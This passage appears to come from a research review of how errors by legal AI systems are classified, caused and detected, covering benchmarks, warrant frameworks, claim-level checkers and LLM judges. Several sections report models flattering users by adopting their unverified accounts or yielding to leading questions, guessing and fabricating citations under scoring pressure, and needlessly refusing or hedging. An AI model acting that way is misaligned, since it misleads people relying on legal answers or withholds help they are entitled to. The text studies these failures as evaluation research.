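Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found almost no relation between the quality of a model's legal reasoning and whether its answer was right, as would be expected if the reasoning had no effect on the answer. They had GPT-5.4 predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of the right to freedom of expression. Three senior law students then rated its reasoning in 22 cases against the Court's own, on a scale that went up to 5.

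A prompt that set out the Court's four-step test raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45. Accuracy was 77% with this prompt and 82% without it, a difference of one case. Always predicting a violation would also have been right 77% of the time. The reasoning had an average rating of 4.27 when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong.

The correlation between ratings and correct predictions was only 0.08, but even a strong relation would have been hard to detect in these data. Nearly all the ratings were high, few of the predictions were wrong, and the students' ratings agreed with each other little more than they would by chance.

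Answers can also have serious faults despite their ratings. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printed material sent to a prisoner, one answer stated that the facts "strongly" supported finding the restriction unlawful. It relied on a lower Turkish court's decision that the country's Constitutional Court had overturned. An unlawful restriction would have been enough for a violation, but the answer left the point unresolved and went on to the next step. The European Court accepted that the restriction had a legal basis, partly because the parties did not dispute it, a fact that was not available to the model.

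A larger test suggests the opposite. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) broke Korean judgments into main issues and the smaller issues on which they depend. In one case, an insurance beneficiary sued for payment after a death. The insurer had to pay only if the death resulted from a sudden, fortuitous and external accident, and the court dismissed the claim. An answer that predicts the dismissal but discusses none of these conditions gets 5 of 10 points. The other 5 are for identifying the issues and deciding them correctly. The best of 12 models, GPT-4.1, averaged 5.71.

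Models were much less likely to decide a main issue correctly if they had missed the smaller issues or got them wrong. In the insurance case, OpenAI's o3 wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the person had choked, which would have been an external cause. The pattern suggests that faulty steps lead to wrong outcomes, though difficult cases could produce more of both. A language model graded the issues, more leniently than the lawyers who checked a sample.

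The reasons stated in an answer may also differ from the process that produced its conclusion. Raina and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 used an average of about 1,700 to 3,600 tokens, or pieces of text, on internal reasoning for each case, but OpenAI's system returned at most a short summary of that reasoning, so the students could rate only the explanation in the final answer.

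## How the error classifications compare, and what causes the errors

If an answer wrongly gives someone 30 days to appeal a judgment in favor of the Department of Veterans Affairs, Zhou and colleagues would call the error an exception omission. Magesh and colleagues would mark the answer incorrect, and Taranukhin and Shwartz would say that the cited rule only partly supports it. Charlotin would list the answer only if a court found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on it in a filing. Definitions of hallucination can differ even within one company. Magesh and colleagues note that one Thomson Reuters executive appeared to limit hallucinations to cases, statutes and regulations that do not exist, while another defined them as plausible responses that are completely false.

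Three further classifications cover different kinds of legal work. Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, used nine categories to mark plain-language explanations of Vietnamese law. Hou, Jurayj and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, sorted the differences between generated paragraphs of legal analysis and the originals in court documents. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark, tests models for eight risks in work they might do for judges.

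The table matches categories from eight classifications to five kinds of error. The match is rough because many categories cover several kinds. A dash means the classification has no specific category for that kind of error, though it may count such errors under a broader one.

| Classification | Overextension | Gap-filling | Unearned authority | Fabrication | Misgrounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
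| Charlotin | Outdated | — | — | Fabricated, falsely quoted | Misrepresented |
| Magesh and colleagues | Inapplicable authority | — | Ignoring the order of authority | Fabrication | Misunderstood holding, confused actors |
| Mishra and colleagues | Misinterpretation | Factual hallucination | — | — | — |
| Zhou and colleagues | Exception omission, out-of-context quoting | Fact fabrication | Hierarchy error | Source fabrication | Citation–content misapplication |
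| Le | Omitted exception, oversimplification, failed cross-reference | Hallucination | — | Hallucination | Misinterpretation |
| Hou and colleagues | — | — | — | Citation hallucination | Claim hallucination |
| *TriBench-Ko* | Statutory misapplication | Hallucination | Adjudicative overreach | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Taranukhin and Shwartz | Jurisdiction, temporality, procedural posture | Epistemic overreach | Authority status | Existence | Attribution |

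Only four of the eight classifications have a category for unearned authority. An answer that correctly gives 60 days but calls the Justice Department's manual "federal law" could therefore be marked correct under the other four. Complying with a false premise fits none of the five columns, though Taranukhin and Shwartz list it separately.

Ranking models by number of errors can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy rating. Le asked four older models to explain 60 legal articles twice each, and law students rated the accuracy of the 480 explanations and marked the errors in them. Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy rating, 4.71 out of 5, but the students found 196 errors in its 120 explanations. Grok-1 had a lower rating, 4.39, but only 89 errors.

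### Omissions, hedges and refusals

The classifications differ most on answers that contain no false statement. Suppose someone has lost a lawsuit to a private company, and the answer gives the 30-day deadline to appeal without mentioning the exception for federal agencies. Zhou and colleagues count an omitted exception as an error only if it decides the outcome, so they would accept this answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept a nearly identical answer in their examples, even though it also omits that a request for a new trial can restart the period.

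Le's classification has a category for any failure to mention exceptions or limitations. This suits the task, because the models were explaining the law to general readers, any of whom might need the exception. Magesh and colleagues are more lenient and count an incomplete answer as correct if nothing in it is false. They also label a correct answer without citations "incomplete", while Hou and colleagues count a missing citation as a hallucination.

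Needless hedging counts as an error in some tests but not in others. Under the answer key for the AI Act contest, "Not necessarily" was a wrong answer to two questions, though it was defensible. Neither Le nor Zhou and colleagues have a category for a true but unnecessary hedge. By their measures, a model could lower its error count by qualifying every sentence, even if its answers became less useful.

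The way a study counts refusals can change the error rate even more. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and refuses the other 40, its error rate is 10% of all questions, 17% of the questions it answered, or 50% if refusals count as errors. Dahl and colleagues did not count refusals as hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues usually classed them as incomplete, but on false-premise questions they accepted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources. This may partly explain why accuracy was highest on those questions.

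### When a model acts as the judge

*TriBench-Ko* consists of 1,414 yes-or-no items based on Korean court decisions. In each item, the model is given a legal text and a prepared statement, such as a summary of the text, and has to judge whether the statement is right. The researchers planted a particular kind of error in each wrong statement. The tasks are summarizing decisions, choosing relevant precedents, identifying legal issues and linking evidence to claims.

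**Adjudicative overreach** means making a decision that belongs to the judge, rather than just helping the judge. In one example, the Korean Supreme Court held that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. A prepared summary included the opinion that treating the contract as voidable, meaning valid until someone cancels it, would be more balanced. GPT-4o accepted the summary. This error resembles unearned authority, because the account of the ruling includes an opinion that the court never adopted.

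Whether an answer overreaches also depends on who is using the model. A judge's assistant may overreach by deciding whether a contract is void, but a tenant who asks about an eviction usually needs someone to apply the law to the facts. Wording is also an unreliable sign of overreach. One of the benchmark's examples is "the court finds that the facts are established", which would be proper in a summary if the court had made that finding.

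The table gives macro F1 scores for five of the eight risks. Macro F1 averages a model's performance on statements it should accept and statements it should reject, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Risk | GPT-5.4 | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Adjudicative overreach | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Overcompliance (yielding to a leading question) | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Statutory misapplication | 0.82 | 0.59 |
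| Omission | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The average score for overreach is barely higher than the one for overcompliance, yet the researchers call overcompliance persistent and overreach not particularly prevalent. Their description of overreach does fit the strongest models.

Omission was clearly the hardest risk, but part of the difficulty may come from the questions. When the models had to detect that a list of relevant precedents was incomplete, they were right only 33% of the time on average. Random guessing would score about 50%, and always choosing the more common answer would score 76%. A score this far below chance suggests that the models' answers and the answer key were based on different readings of the question. A list with one case missing contains nothing false, so a model that checks only whether the listed cases are relevant will accept it.

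The benchmark tests whether models recognize errors in prepared statements. A model that accepts an overreaching summary might not write one itself, so the scores don't measure how often models make these errors in their own answers.

### The warrant framework

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose checking every important claim in an answer against its source and the user's situation. They write the relation between these as *W*(*c*, *a*, *k*), where *c* is a claim, *a* is an authority (or a note that none exists), and *k* is the legal context, including the jurisdiction, court, date, stage of the case and type of user. A source may therefore support a claim in only some contexts. For example, Rule 4(a)(1)(A) supports a 30-day deadline in a case against a private company but not against a federal agency.

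The check covers only consequential claims, those that could change what the user does if they turned out to be false. A deadline is consequential, but a remark that deadlines vary usually isn't. The framework names eight ways to fail, illustrated here with invented answers about federal appeals:

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | The answer cites an appeals court decision that does not exist. |
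| Attribution | It cites Rule 4(a)(5), on extensions, for the ordinary 60-day period. |
| Authority status | It presents the Justice Department's manual as binding on the court. |
| Jurisdiction | It gives the deadline for an appeal in a state court. |
| Temporality | It relies on an archived page with an obsolete time limit. |
| Procedural posture | It ignores a pending request for a new trial. |
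| False-premise compliance | It explains how to meet a "30-day deadline" that is really 60 days. |
| Epistemic overreach | It gives a calendar date without knowing when the clerk entered the judgment. |

None of these modes exactly matches the mistake in Taranukhin and Shwartz's main example, where a rule is current and from the right jurisdiction but the facts do not meet its conditions. Attribution seems the closest, because Rule 4(a)(1)(A) does not support a 30-day deadline against the department. The framework would be easier to use if this kind of overextension had its own name.

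The reviewer also gives each pair of claim and source one of seven support labels:

- **Direct support:** the source states the claim, and the user's situation meets its conditions.
- **Inferential support:** the claim follows from the source through a legal step, such as applying a definition.
- **Partial support:** the source supports only a narrower claim. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) supports "ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days" but not "your appeal is due in 30 days".
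- **Contradiction:** the source shows that the claim is false.
- **No address:** the source discusses the topic but not the claim.
- **Out of scope:** the source does not apply because of its jurisdiction, date or status, or the stage of the case.
- **Unsettled:** valid sources conflict, or no controlling source answers the question. Before *Eisenstein*, this label would have suited the deadline question in a region whose appeals court had not ruled on it.

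Some errors matter more than others, so the framework can weight each claim by the harm it could cause. The error score is the total weight of the unsupported claims divided by the total weight of all consequential claims. Suppose an answer makes three consequential claims: the deadline (weight 5), where to file the notice (weight 2) and which rule governs appeals (weight 1). If only the deadline is unsupported, the weighted error is 5/8, or 63%, compared with 33% if all three claims counted equally. These weights are made up, since Taranukhin and Shwartz leave the values to the people who design each test.

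A separate score covers the response policy. Each of the six acts, from answering to abstaining, gets its own mark because a reply may need several of them. In one test question, a tenant whose landlord refuses to fix the heating asks how long they have to file a claim. A good reply explains the usual steps for requesting repairs, says that the deadline depends on the place and the type of claim, and asks where the tenant lives and when they notified the landlord. "You generally have 30 days" fails because it invents a universal deadline. "I cannot give legal advice about housing law" also fails because it withholds help the system could safely give.

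Some mistakes override everything else in the policy score. For example, a reply that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law gets zero on a high-risk question, even if it also asks a useful question. This rule is sensible because a tenant may act on the deadline and ignore the rest.

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the labels on six questions. They wrote three answers to each by hand: one that stated a default rule, one that refused, and one that gave only what the law supported. The 18 answers yielded 42 pairs of claims and sources. The pilot shows that the labels can be applied, at least by the people who devised them, but it does not measure how often models fail. They also designed the default-rule answers to cite real, relevant sources, so the test deliberately included unwarranted claims with good citations.

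They predict that warrant labels will reveal serious errors in real systems that existing measures miss, but concede that the approach is less urgent if the labels rarely change how systems compare. They estimate that testing this would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work for 250 questions, or 30 to 60 minutes per question. The experts for *LexAgentHallu* spent about four minutes per item.

### Which causes have researchers tested?

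Classifying errors does not show what causes them. To show a cause, researchers have to change one thing and see whether the errors change. They have done this on legal questions for only some of the likely causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence from legal questions |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the relevant statute | Tested: false citations fell when researchers supplied the statutes |
| The documents supplied to the model are misleading | Tested: accuracy collapsed when researchers altered the documents |
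| Training text states general rules more often than exceptions | Inferred |
| Training rewards agreement with the user | Models sometimes yield to users, but the role of training is inferred |
| Grading rewards guessing | Inferred, mainly from a mathematical argument |

In the Japanese bar exam study by Choi and colleagues, missing statutes explained only some of the errors.

### Common rules and rare exceptions

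A model's training text may contain "30 days to appeal" far more often than the exception for federal agencies. Magesh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this imbalance could cause errors even in systems with search. If a special rule conflicts with a more general one, the model may have seen much more text supporting the general rule and follow that rule instead of the retrieved document.

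A tendency to apply common rules over rare exceptions would explain many overextended answers, such as the New York City chatbot's claim that shops could refuse cash. But Molfetta and colleagues found that models followed altered EU laws even when this made their answers worse than guessing. This is evidence against a general tendency to trust memory over documents, although the experiment did not test common rules against rare exceptions. Researchers could test this directly by asking a model pairs of questions that differ in one fact, such as whether the opponent is a company or a federal agency, and counting how often each rule appears in the model's training text.

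*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) presents a related mathematical result about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern could help to predict. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The exact bound subtracts some correction terms, which lower it to about 19% for a well-calibrated model with a billion training examples.

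Who wrote an obscure court opinion is a similar kind of fact, so the result fits the finding by Dahl and colleagues that models made fewer errors about famous Supreme Court cases, though nobody counted how often those cases appeared in the training text. The result explains overextension less well. The 60-day rule appears in many documents, and a model can often state it correctly when asked about it directly, but has difficulty recognizing that it applies.

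### Agreement with the user

Molfetta and colleagues, citing earlier research, attribute sycophancy to the later stage of training, in which people rate the model's answers. If the raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model can learn to agree with a user even when the user is wrong.

In legal work, a model's agreement with the user can be hard to notice. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, describes models that adopt a client's unverified account and use real legal knowledge to support it. ChatGPT seems to have done this for the mother in Georgia when it turned her concerns into an accusation that the school had broken federal law. A lawyer would also argue the mother's side, but should first ask what the school knew.

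*TriBench-Ko* gives a rough measure of how much a leading question matters. Some items ask about a Supreme Court decision in two wordings, one neutral and one that first remarks, "Isn't the lower court's ruling more persuasive?" GPT-5.4 was right with both wordings on 84.0% of these items, and its average accuracy across the two was 86.8%, which means it was right with only one wording on about 6%. It was wrong with both on the remaining 10%, so the leading remark was not the main reason for its errors. By the same calculation, GPT-4o was right with only one wording on about 19% of the items.

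These results show that a user's wording can affect legal answers, but not which stage of training is responsible. Finding that out would require testing the same model before and after training on people's ratings. The model's uncertainty may also contribute to these changes. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures how conformity varies with a model's uncertainty, and a model that is barely more than 50% sure may have good reason to reconsider when someone objects.

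An objection can also lead a model to correct a wrong answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls this progressive sycophancy, and calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one regressive sycophancy. The reported results of the AI Act contest do not separate the two.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess because of how common tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, and any guess that might be right has a higher average score than "I don't know".

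A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence level between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure the deadline is 30 days would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it does better to say it doesn't know. At 80% confidence, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer.

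The penalty can reverse a ranking. For example, two models might each be able to answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the rest, while the other guesses and gets 10 of the remaining 30 right. Without a penalty, the model that guesses wins by 80 points to 70. With the 3-point penalty, its 20 wrong answers reduce its score to 20, and it loses to the other model, which still has 70.

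Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its instructions suggested that admitting uncertainty could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. None of the ten is devoted to law, but some legal tests create similar incentives. The test of questions about British public services gave no credit for asking the user for a missing fact, and the AI Act contest penalized justified hedges.

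The mathematics shows which strategy scores best on these tests. It does not show that models learned to guess because of them, which would also require developers to train or select models in ways that reward high scores. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, reprint the company's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred answers, and less so afterwards. This suggests that later training can damage calibration, but it does not show that benchmark scoring is the reason.

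The closest evidence from legal questions is the quotation test by Dahl and colleagues, in which GPT-4 invented far more quotations when the prompt included worked examples showing that a quotation was expected. Because the pressure to answer came from the prompt, the test is evidence that such pressure can produce fabrication, but not that earlier training did.

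## How errors are detected

Suppose a chatbot tells someone who lost a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs, "You have 30 days to appeal under Rule 4(a)(1)(A)." They have 60. The table lists six ways to check such an answer, roughly from narrowest to broadest.

| Check | What it can catch | Does it catch the 30-day error? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Fabricated cases and provisions | No |
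| Does the quotation match? | Invented or altered quotations | No |
| Is the source still good law? | Overruled cases, amended rules | No |
| Does the source support the claim? | Misgrounding, some overextension | Only if the check includes the user's facts |
| Do repeated answers agree? | Guesses that change from one answer to the next | Only if the model wavers |
| Does an expert agree? | All of these errors, and invented facts | Very likely |

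### Looking up the source

To check that a case exists, a program extracts the citation and looks up its volume and page number in a database. It then compares the case name listed there with the one in the answer, because a model can attach an invented name to a real citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Avianca's lawyers looked up the cited cases themselves.

Looking up the legal sources a model cites can reveal many errors, even when the model is given the relevant statutes. In the Japanese bar exam study by Choi and colleagues, 23% of o3's mentions of legal sources were false when the models were given the statutes, compared with 10% of GPT-4o's and 5% of Claude 3 Opus's.

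A failed lookup does not prove that a citation was fabricated, because the database may lack an unpublished or very recent decision, or someone may have mistyped a number. Finding the case shows only that it exists. For example, a lookup would find *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that Lexis+ AI attributed to a fictional judge.

A quotation checker searches the cited document for the quoted words. It has to accept brackets and ellipses, which lawyers use to mark their changes, but flag a change from "shall" to "may", which turns a duty into an option. A checker would have flagged the three invented quotations in *Farris*. But it can't check paraphrases, so it would probably pass the corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, which dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

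Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a service that lists later decisions about the case and warns of negative ones. A later court may have rejected only one point in a decision, so a warning is a reason to read both cases. A citator can't check a rule stated without a citation, like those that Westlaw's tool took from overruled cases. Citators mainly cover cases and legislation, so they would probably miss the Justice Department's archived page with the obsolete deadline.

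Rule 4(a)(1)(A) exists and is current, and an accurate quotation from it would match. The 30-day answer therefore passes all three checks.

### Checking claims one by one

Claim-level checking compares each statement in an answer with the evidence for it. Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) used this method in *CanLegalRAGBench* to test systems that search Canadian case law. They had a model generate questions from real court decisions and kept 532 of the questions. Law students and a paralegal found relevant cases for each question and edited an answer that another model had drafted from those cases.

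Three models then answered the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked their answers in four steps:

1. Split the answer into standalone claims.
2. Compare each claim with the passages that the answering model received.
3. Label the claim 1 if it follows directly from the passages and 0 if it does not.
4. Calculate the share of claims labeled 1.

The checker labeled 23% to 29% of claims unsupported when the models relied on their own search results, and 20% to 25% when they received only passages from the documents the experts had chosen.

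Suppose the appeal answer reads, "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) governs the time to appeal in civil cases. It sets a 30-day period. You have 30 days to appeal." The error could go undetected at every step.

The splitting prompt in the Canadian study includes the answer but not the user's question, and the labeling prompt also omits the question. The fact that the opponent is a federal agency appears only in the question, so the claim "You have 30 days to appeal" doesn't specify whom it applies to.

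Splitting can also lose part of the answer. One example in the prompt is a sentence that calls Charles Babbage "a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". The sample output includes only that Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher. It omits the two false details, so no later step can find them. The example is set to low coverage, meaning that the claims need not include everything in the sentence, and the researchers used the same setting for the real answers.

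Some methods compress claims even further. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) describes one that rewrites each claim as a subject, a predicate and an object. In that form, the deadline might become "appeal period, is, 30 days", which leaves no obvious place for the exception "unless a federal agency is a party".

The next problem is the evidence. If the search returned only paragraph (a)(1)(A), the checker has no text that gives the 60-day period. But even retrieving paragraph (a)(1)(B) may not help. For an answer with *n* claims, Zhao and colleagues define the score as

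(1/*n*) × Σ max *S*(*c*, *e*),

where *S*(*c*, *e*) is 1 if passage *e* supports claim *c* and 0 otherwise. The maximum is over all the passages, and the sum is over all the claims. One supporting passage is enough, and a passage that contradicts the claim has no effect. Paragraph (A) supports all three sentences when read without the user's facts, so the answer scores 100%.

To catch the error, the checker needs the question, the neighboring paragraphs of the rule, and an instruction to look for anything that defeats the claim. The final sentence would then count as only partly supported or as contradicted under the warrant framework, which two of the same researchers devised.

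The formula, applied strictly, can also reject correct claims. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom et al., 2026) gives an example from South Korean fire safety law. A floor counts as "windowless" if its openings make up no more than 1/30 of its area, which can bring stricter equipment requirements. One decree contains this test, and another defines floor area as the area within the centerlines of the walls. The claim that the 1/30 test uses the area within the centerlines is correct, but neither passage supports it alone.

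A high score also does not show that the system found the right law. When Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from the experts' documents to its own search results, the share of supported claims barely changed, from 78% to 77%, but the share that matched the experts' answers fell from 58% to 43%. Part of that fall does not reflect worse answers, because a good answer can rest on relevant cases that the experts did not choose. But the share of supported claims would have barely changed even if every new document had been a poor choice, since it measures only whether the answer is faithful to the documents. Zhao and colleagues concede that their evaluation largely ignored the date of a case and the rank of the court.

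### Detectors tested on legal text

Hou and colleagues built an early detector of errors in legal text in 2024. Their models received part of a court document and passages from cases it cited, then generated the next paragraph. The researchers used the neutral word "gap" for any difference between the generated paragraph and the original, because two lawyers can write equally good paragraphs that look quite different.

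They sorted the gaps into three main groups:

- **Intrinsic gaps** are failures to follow the prompt or fit the document, such as repetition, informal style or the wrong citation format.
- **Target mismatches** are acceptable differences in organization. In one example, the original paragraph only lists three bankruptcy cases, while the generated one discusses each in turn.
- **Citation content mismatches** include claims that the cited case does not support, invented citations and missing ones.

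The researchers counted the first and last groups as hallucinations. Under this broad definition, a paragraph that states the law correctly but has a badly formatted citation is a hallucination.

Hou and colleagues' detector was a language model with up to 20 labeled examples in its prompt. It predicted which groups of gaps a paragraph contained but did not mark the faulty sentence. They report 67% F1, which combines precision and recall, and 80% precision for their best detector. These figures seem to come from different models, since Mistral-Nemo had the highest F1 and GPT-4o the highest precision. The test set had only 20 paragraphs, so one paragraph could shift the results by several points.

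Hou and colleagues then ran the Mistral-Nemo detector on 1,000 paragraphs, half written by GPT-4o and half by Llama 3 8B, and it found hallucinations in about 80% of them. They chose this detector over GPT-4o, which cost too much. They suggest that the true share is higher, since the detector missed some intrinsic gaps. But it tended to report gaps that were not there, so the share could just as well be lower.

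A later paper, *HalluDetect* (2025), measured false alarms more directly by testing detectors on the output of legal chatbots, with people judging the results. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the detector found. The last column is calculated from these two.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 100 real errors |
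|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 28% | 98% | 254 |
| LettuceDetect | 31% | 97% | 220 |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 | 55% | 81% | 67 |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54% | 94% | 79 |

The general-purpose detectors HHEM and LettuceDetect found nearly every error, but that alone doesn't show they are accurate, because a program that flagged everything would find every error too. Many of their false alarms came from things chatbots add to an answer, such as suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks. For example, "The doctor should have given the correct medicines" needs no source, but a detector built for single questions and answers may flag it as an unsupported claim. HalluDetect filters out such sentences in several stages, but almost half of its alarms were still false.

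*When Citations Mislead?* (October 2026) focuses on subtle misgrounding. It uses the short notes that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation to explain what the case decided. The researchers altered these notes so that they still sounded right but no longer matched the source, then asked models to find the problem.

For *Eisenstein*, an accurate note might be "holding that the plaintiff had 30 days because the United States had not joined the suit". An altered one might end "because the False Claims Act sets a 30-day limit". Only the reason is wrong, so looking up the case and its outcome would not reveal the error. Planting errors lets researchers know where they are, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make on their own.

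### Comparing repeated answers

Another method compares several answers to the same question and needs no source. Dahl and colleagues used it when they had no answer key. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* describes a 2023 version called SelfCheckGPT.

Asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers can miss errors that the model repeats. Suppose a model wrongly gives a deadline as 30 days in 95% of its answers. If the answers are independent, five answers will all give 30 days about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and the comparison will show no disagreement. Repeated errors are likely when a model applies a common rule too widely.

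### How reliable are model judges?

Most large tests of legal answers use a language model as the judge, and so do many detectors. Four studies compared such judges with people and got very different results.

| Study | What the judge decided | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Virgolin and colleagues | Whether an answer met a written criterion or had a suitable tone | Agreement on 50 of 50 decisions |
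| Chae and colleagues | Whether an answer was correct, given the official reply | Agreement on 88.3% of answers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Whether the documents supported a claim | About 40% of flags in one sample and 60% in another were false alarms |
| Karp and colleagues | How many points out of 100 a written judgment deserved | 85 to 90 points from the judge, 8 to 37 from the examiners |

The perfect agreement in the AI Act contest is weaker evidence of the judge's reliability than it seems. Only one person reviewed the 50 decisions. Fifteen concerned tone, which the judge almost always approved, and 35 concerned correctness. Even if those 35 were a simple random sample, agreement on all of them would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 8%.

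In two of the sampled cases, the judge gave two passes and one fail. Both times, the sample happened to include a pass, and the reviewer agreed with it. If it had included the fail both times, agreement would have been 96%. However, Virgolin and colleagues deliberately drew about half the sample from failed criteria and inconsistent decisions, where disagreement was more likely.

The Korean study used questions that people had sent to the National Fire Agency, which published official replies. GPT-4o generated new answers and also judged them against those replies. Two of the researchers also graded the answers.

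| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge caught 97% of the incorrect answers but also failed 15% of the correct ones. Of the answers it failed, 28% were correct. According to Chae and colleagues, it failed correct answers mostly when the official reply was short and the model's answer included more specific details. The judge treated the reply as complete and marked the extra details as errors. It also occasionally passed a generic answer that did not name an important body, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

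Zhao and colleagues examined two samples of 25 claims that their judge had marked as unsupported. About 40% of the flags were false alarms for Gemma, which had received the experts' documents, and about 60% for Gemini, which had used search results. The judge often flagged introductory remarks and sentences that combined several documents. In one case, it rejected the claim that courts consider a significant reduction in hours when deciding whether someone had just cause to quit a job. The document discussed significant changes to wages but not hours, so the judge rejected an inference that a lawyer might well accept.

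The real errors in the samples were of familiar types. One answer presented a minority opinion in *Canada v. Vavilov* as binding law (unearned authority). Another assumed that a user's burnout amounted to a mental disability, although the user had mentioned only taking sick leave (gap-filling). A third changed "must do so if requested" to "must do so", which removed the condition from a duty (overextension).

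From these samples, the researchers estimate that at least 8% of all claims were hallucinated. They multiplied the lowest share of unsupported claims, about 20% for Gemma, by the 40% of flags that were real errors in the Gemini sample. But using each model's own figures gives about 12% for Gemma and 9% for Gemini. Their upper figure of 29% counts every flag for the worst model as a real error. Neither the 8% nor the 29% includes errors that the judge missed, because nobody sampled the claims it accepted.

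GPT-4o, again the judge in the Polish study, had the opposite problem. Karp and colleagues gave it the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It awarded each of the three scripts 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions, while the examiners awarded none. For analysis of the facts, it awarded 25 to 27 points out of 30, while the examiners awarded 4 to 8. The examiners ranked GPT-4.1 first, with Bielik 29 points behind, but GPT-4o ranked Claude first and scored all three within 5 points.

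### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The Korean 88.3% covers all answers, including many easy passes, while the Canadian 40% and 60% cover only flags. For flags alone, the Korean figure is 28%.

GPT-4o was too strict in Korea and far too lenient in Poland, so the choice of judge model cannot fully explain the grading errors. The size of the task seems more important. In the contest, the judge model had to decide whether an answer mentioned a specific point. In Korea, it compared a fairly short answer with an official reply. In Poland, it had to find every provision in a long judgment, decide whether each one existed and applied, and turn the result into a number. Without these checks, it could still give a high score because the document looked like a judgment and cited articles.

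The Canadian task was also small, but its criterion was less clear. Whether a claim "can be directly inferred" from a document depends on how much legal reasoning the judge allows. This could explain why the judge rejected reasonable inferences.

None of the four studies tested these explanations. Researchers could test them by having one judge mark the same scripts twice, once with an overall score and once against a list of narrow criteria, and comparing both results with the examiners' marks. They would still need experts to write the list, and an error outside the list would go unnoticed.

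### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones when errors are uncommon. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 claims, of which 8% are unsupported, the lower estimate from the Canadian study. Suppose also, for illustration, that it flags 80% of the unsupported claims (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of the supported ones (its specificity). It would then correctly flag 64 unsupported claims and wrongly flag 92 supported ones.

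| | Unsupported claims | Supported claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 64 | 92 | 156 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 828 | 844 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 64 of the 156 alarms (41%) are real. The detector wrongly flags just 10% of the supported claims, but there are so many supported claims that these errors make up most of the alarms.

Flagging is still useful because a reviewer who checks only the flagged claims reads 156 instead of 1,000 and finds 80% of the errors. About 2% of the unflagged claims are unsupported (16 of 844), compared with 8% of all claims. But the reviewer may get used to false alarms and start dismissing real ones.

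The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common errors are. If 29% of the claims were unsupported, the same detector would raise 232 true alarms and 71 false ones, so 77% of its alarms would be real. Precision measured on test answers with many errors can therefore greatly overstate the detector's precision on a system that makes fewer errors.

When the Korean judge marked an answer incorrect, it was right 72% of the time in a test where people considered 28% of the answers incorrect. If only 8% had been incorrect, and the judge had marked the same shares of correct and incorrect answers as incorrect, its "incorrect" verdicts would have been right about 36% of the time.

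Better specificity helps more than better sensitivity here. Raising specificity from 90% to 98% would cut false alarms from 92 to about 18, while raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% would find the 16 missed errors but leave all 92 false alarms.

### Expert review

Someone has to check which flagged errors are real, and this can be slow. In the Canadian study, the experts first spent two to three hours on each batch of eight questions, or about 15 to 23 minutes per question, finding cases and editing the answer. Later, they judged whether the documents retrieved by several systems were relevant. Zhao and colleagues had expected this to be faster, but it took over an hour per question on average. The comparison is rough because the experts may have had more documents to read the second time, but it suggests that checking a system's research can take longer than doing the research.

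If experts read only the flagged claims, they won't see the errors the detector missed. They could estimate how many there are by also reading a random sample of unflagged claims. In the example above, a sample of 100 unflagged claims would contain about two errors.

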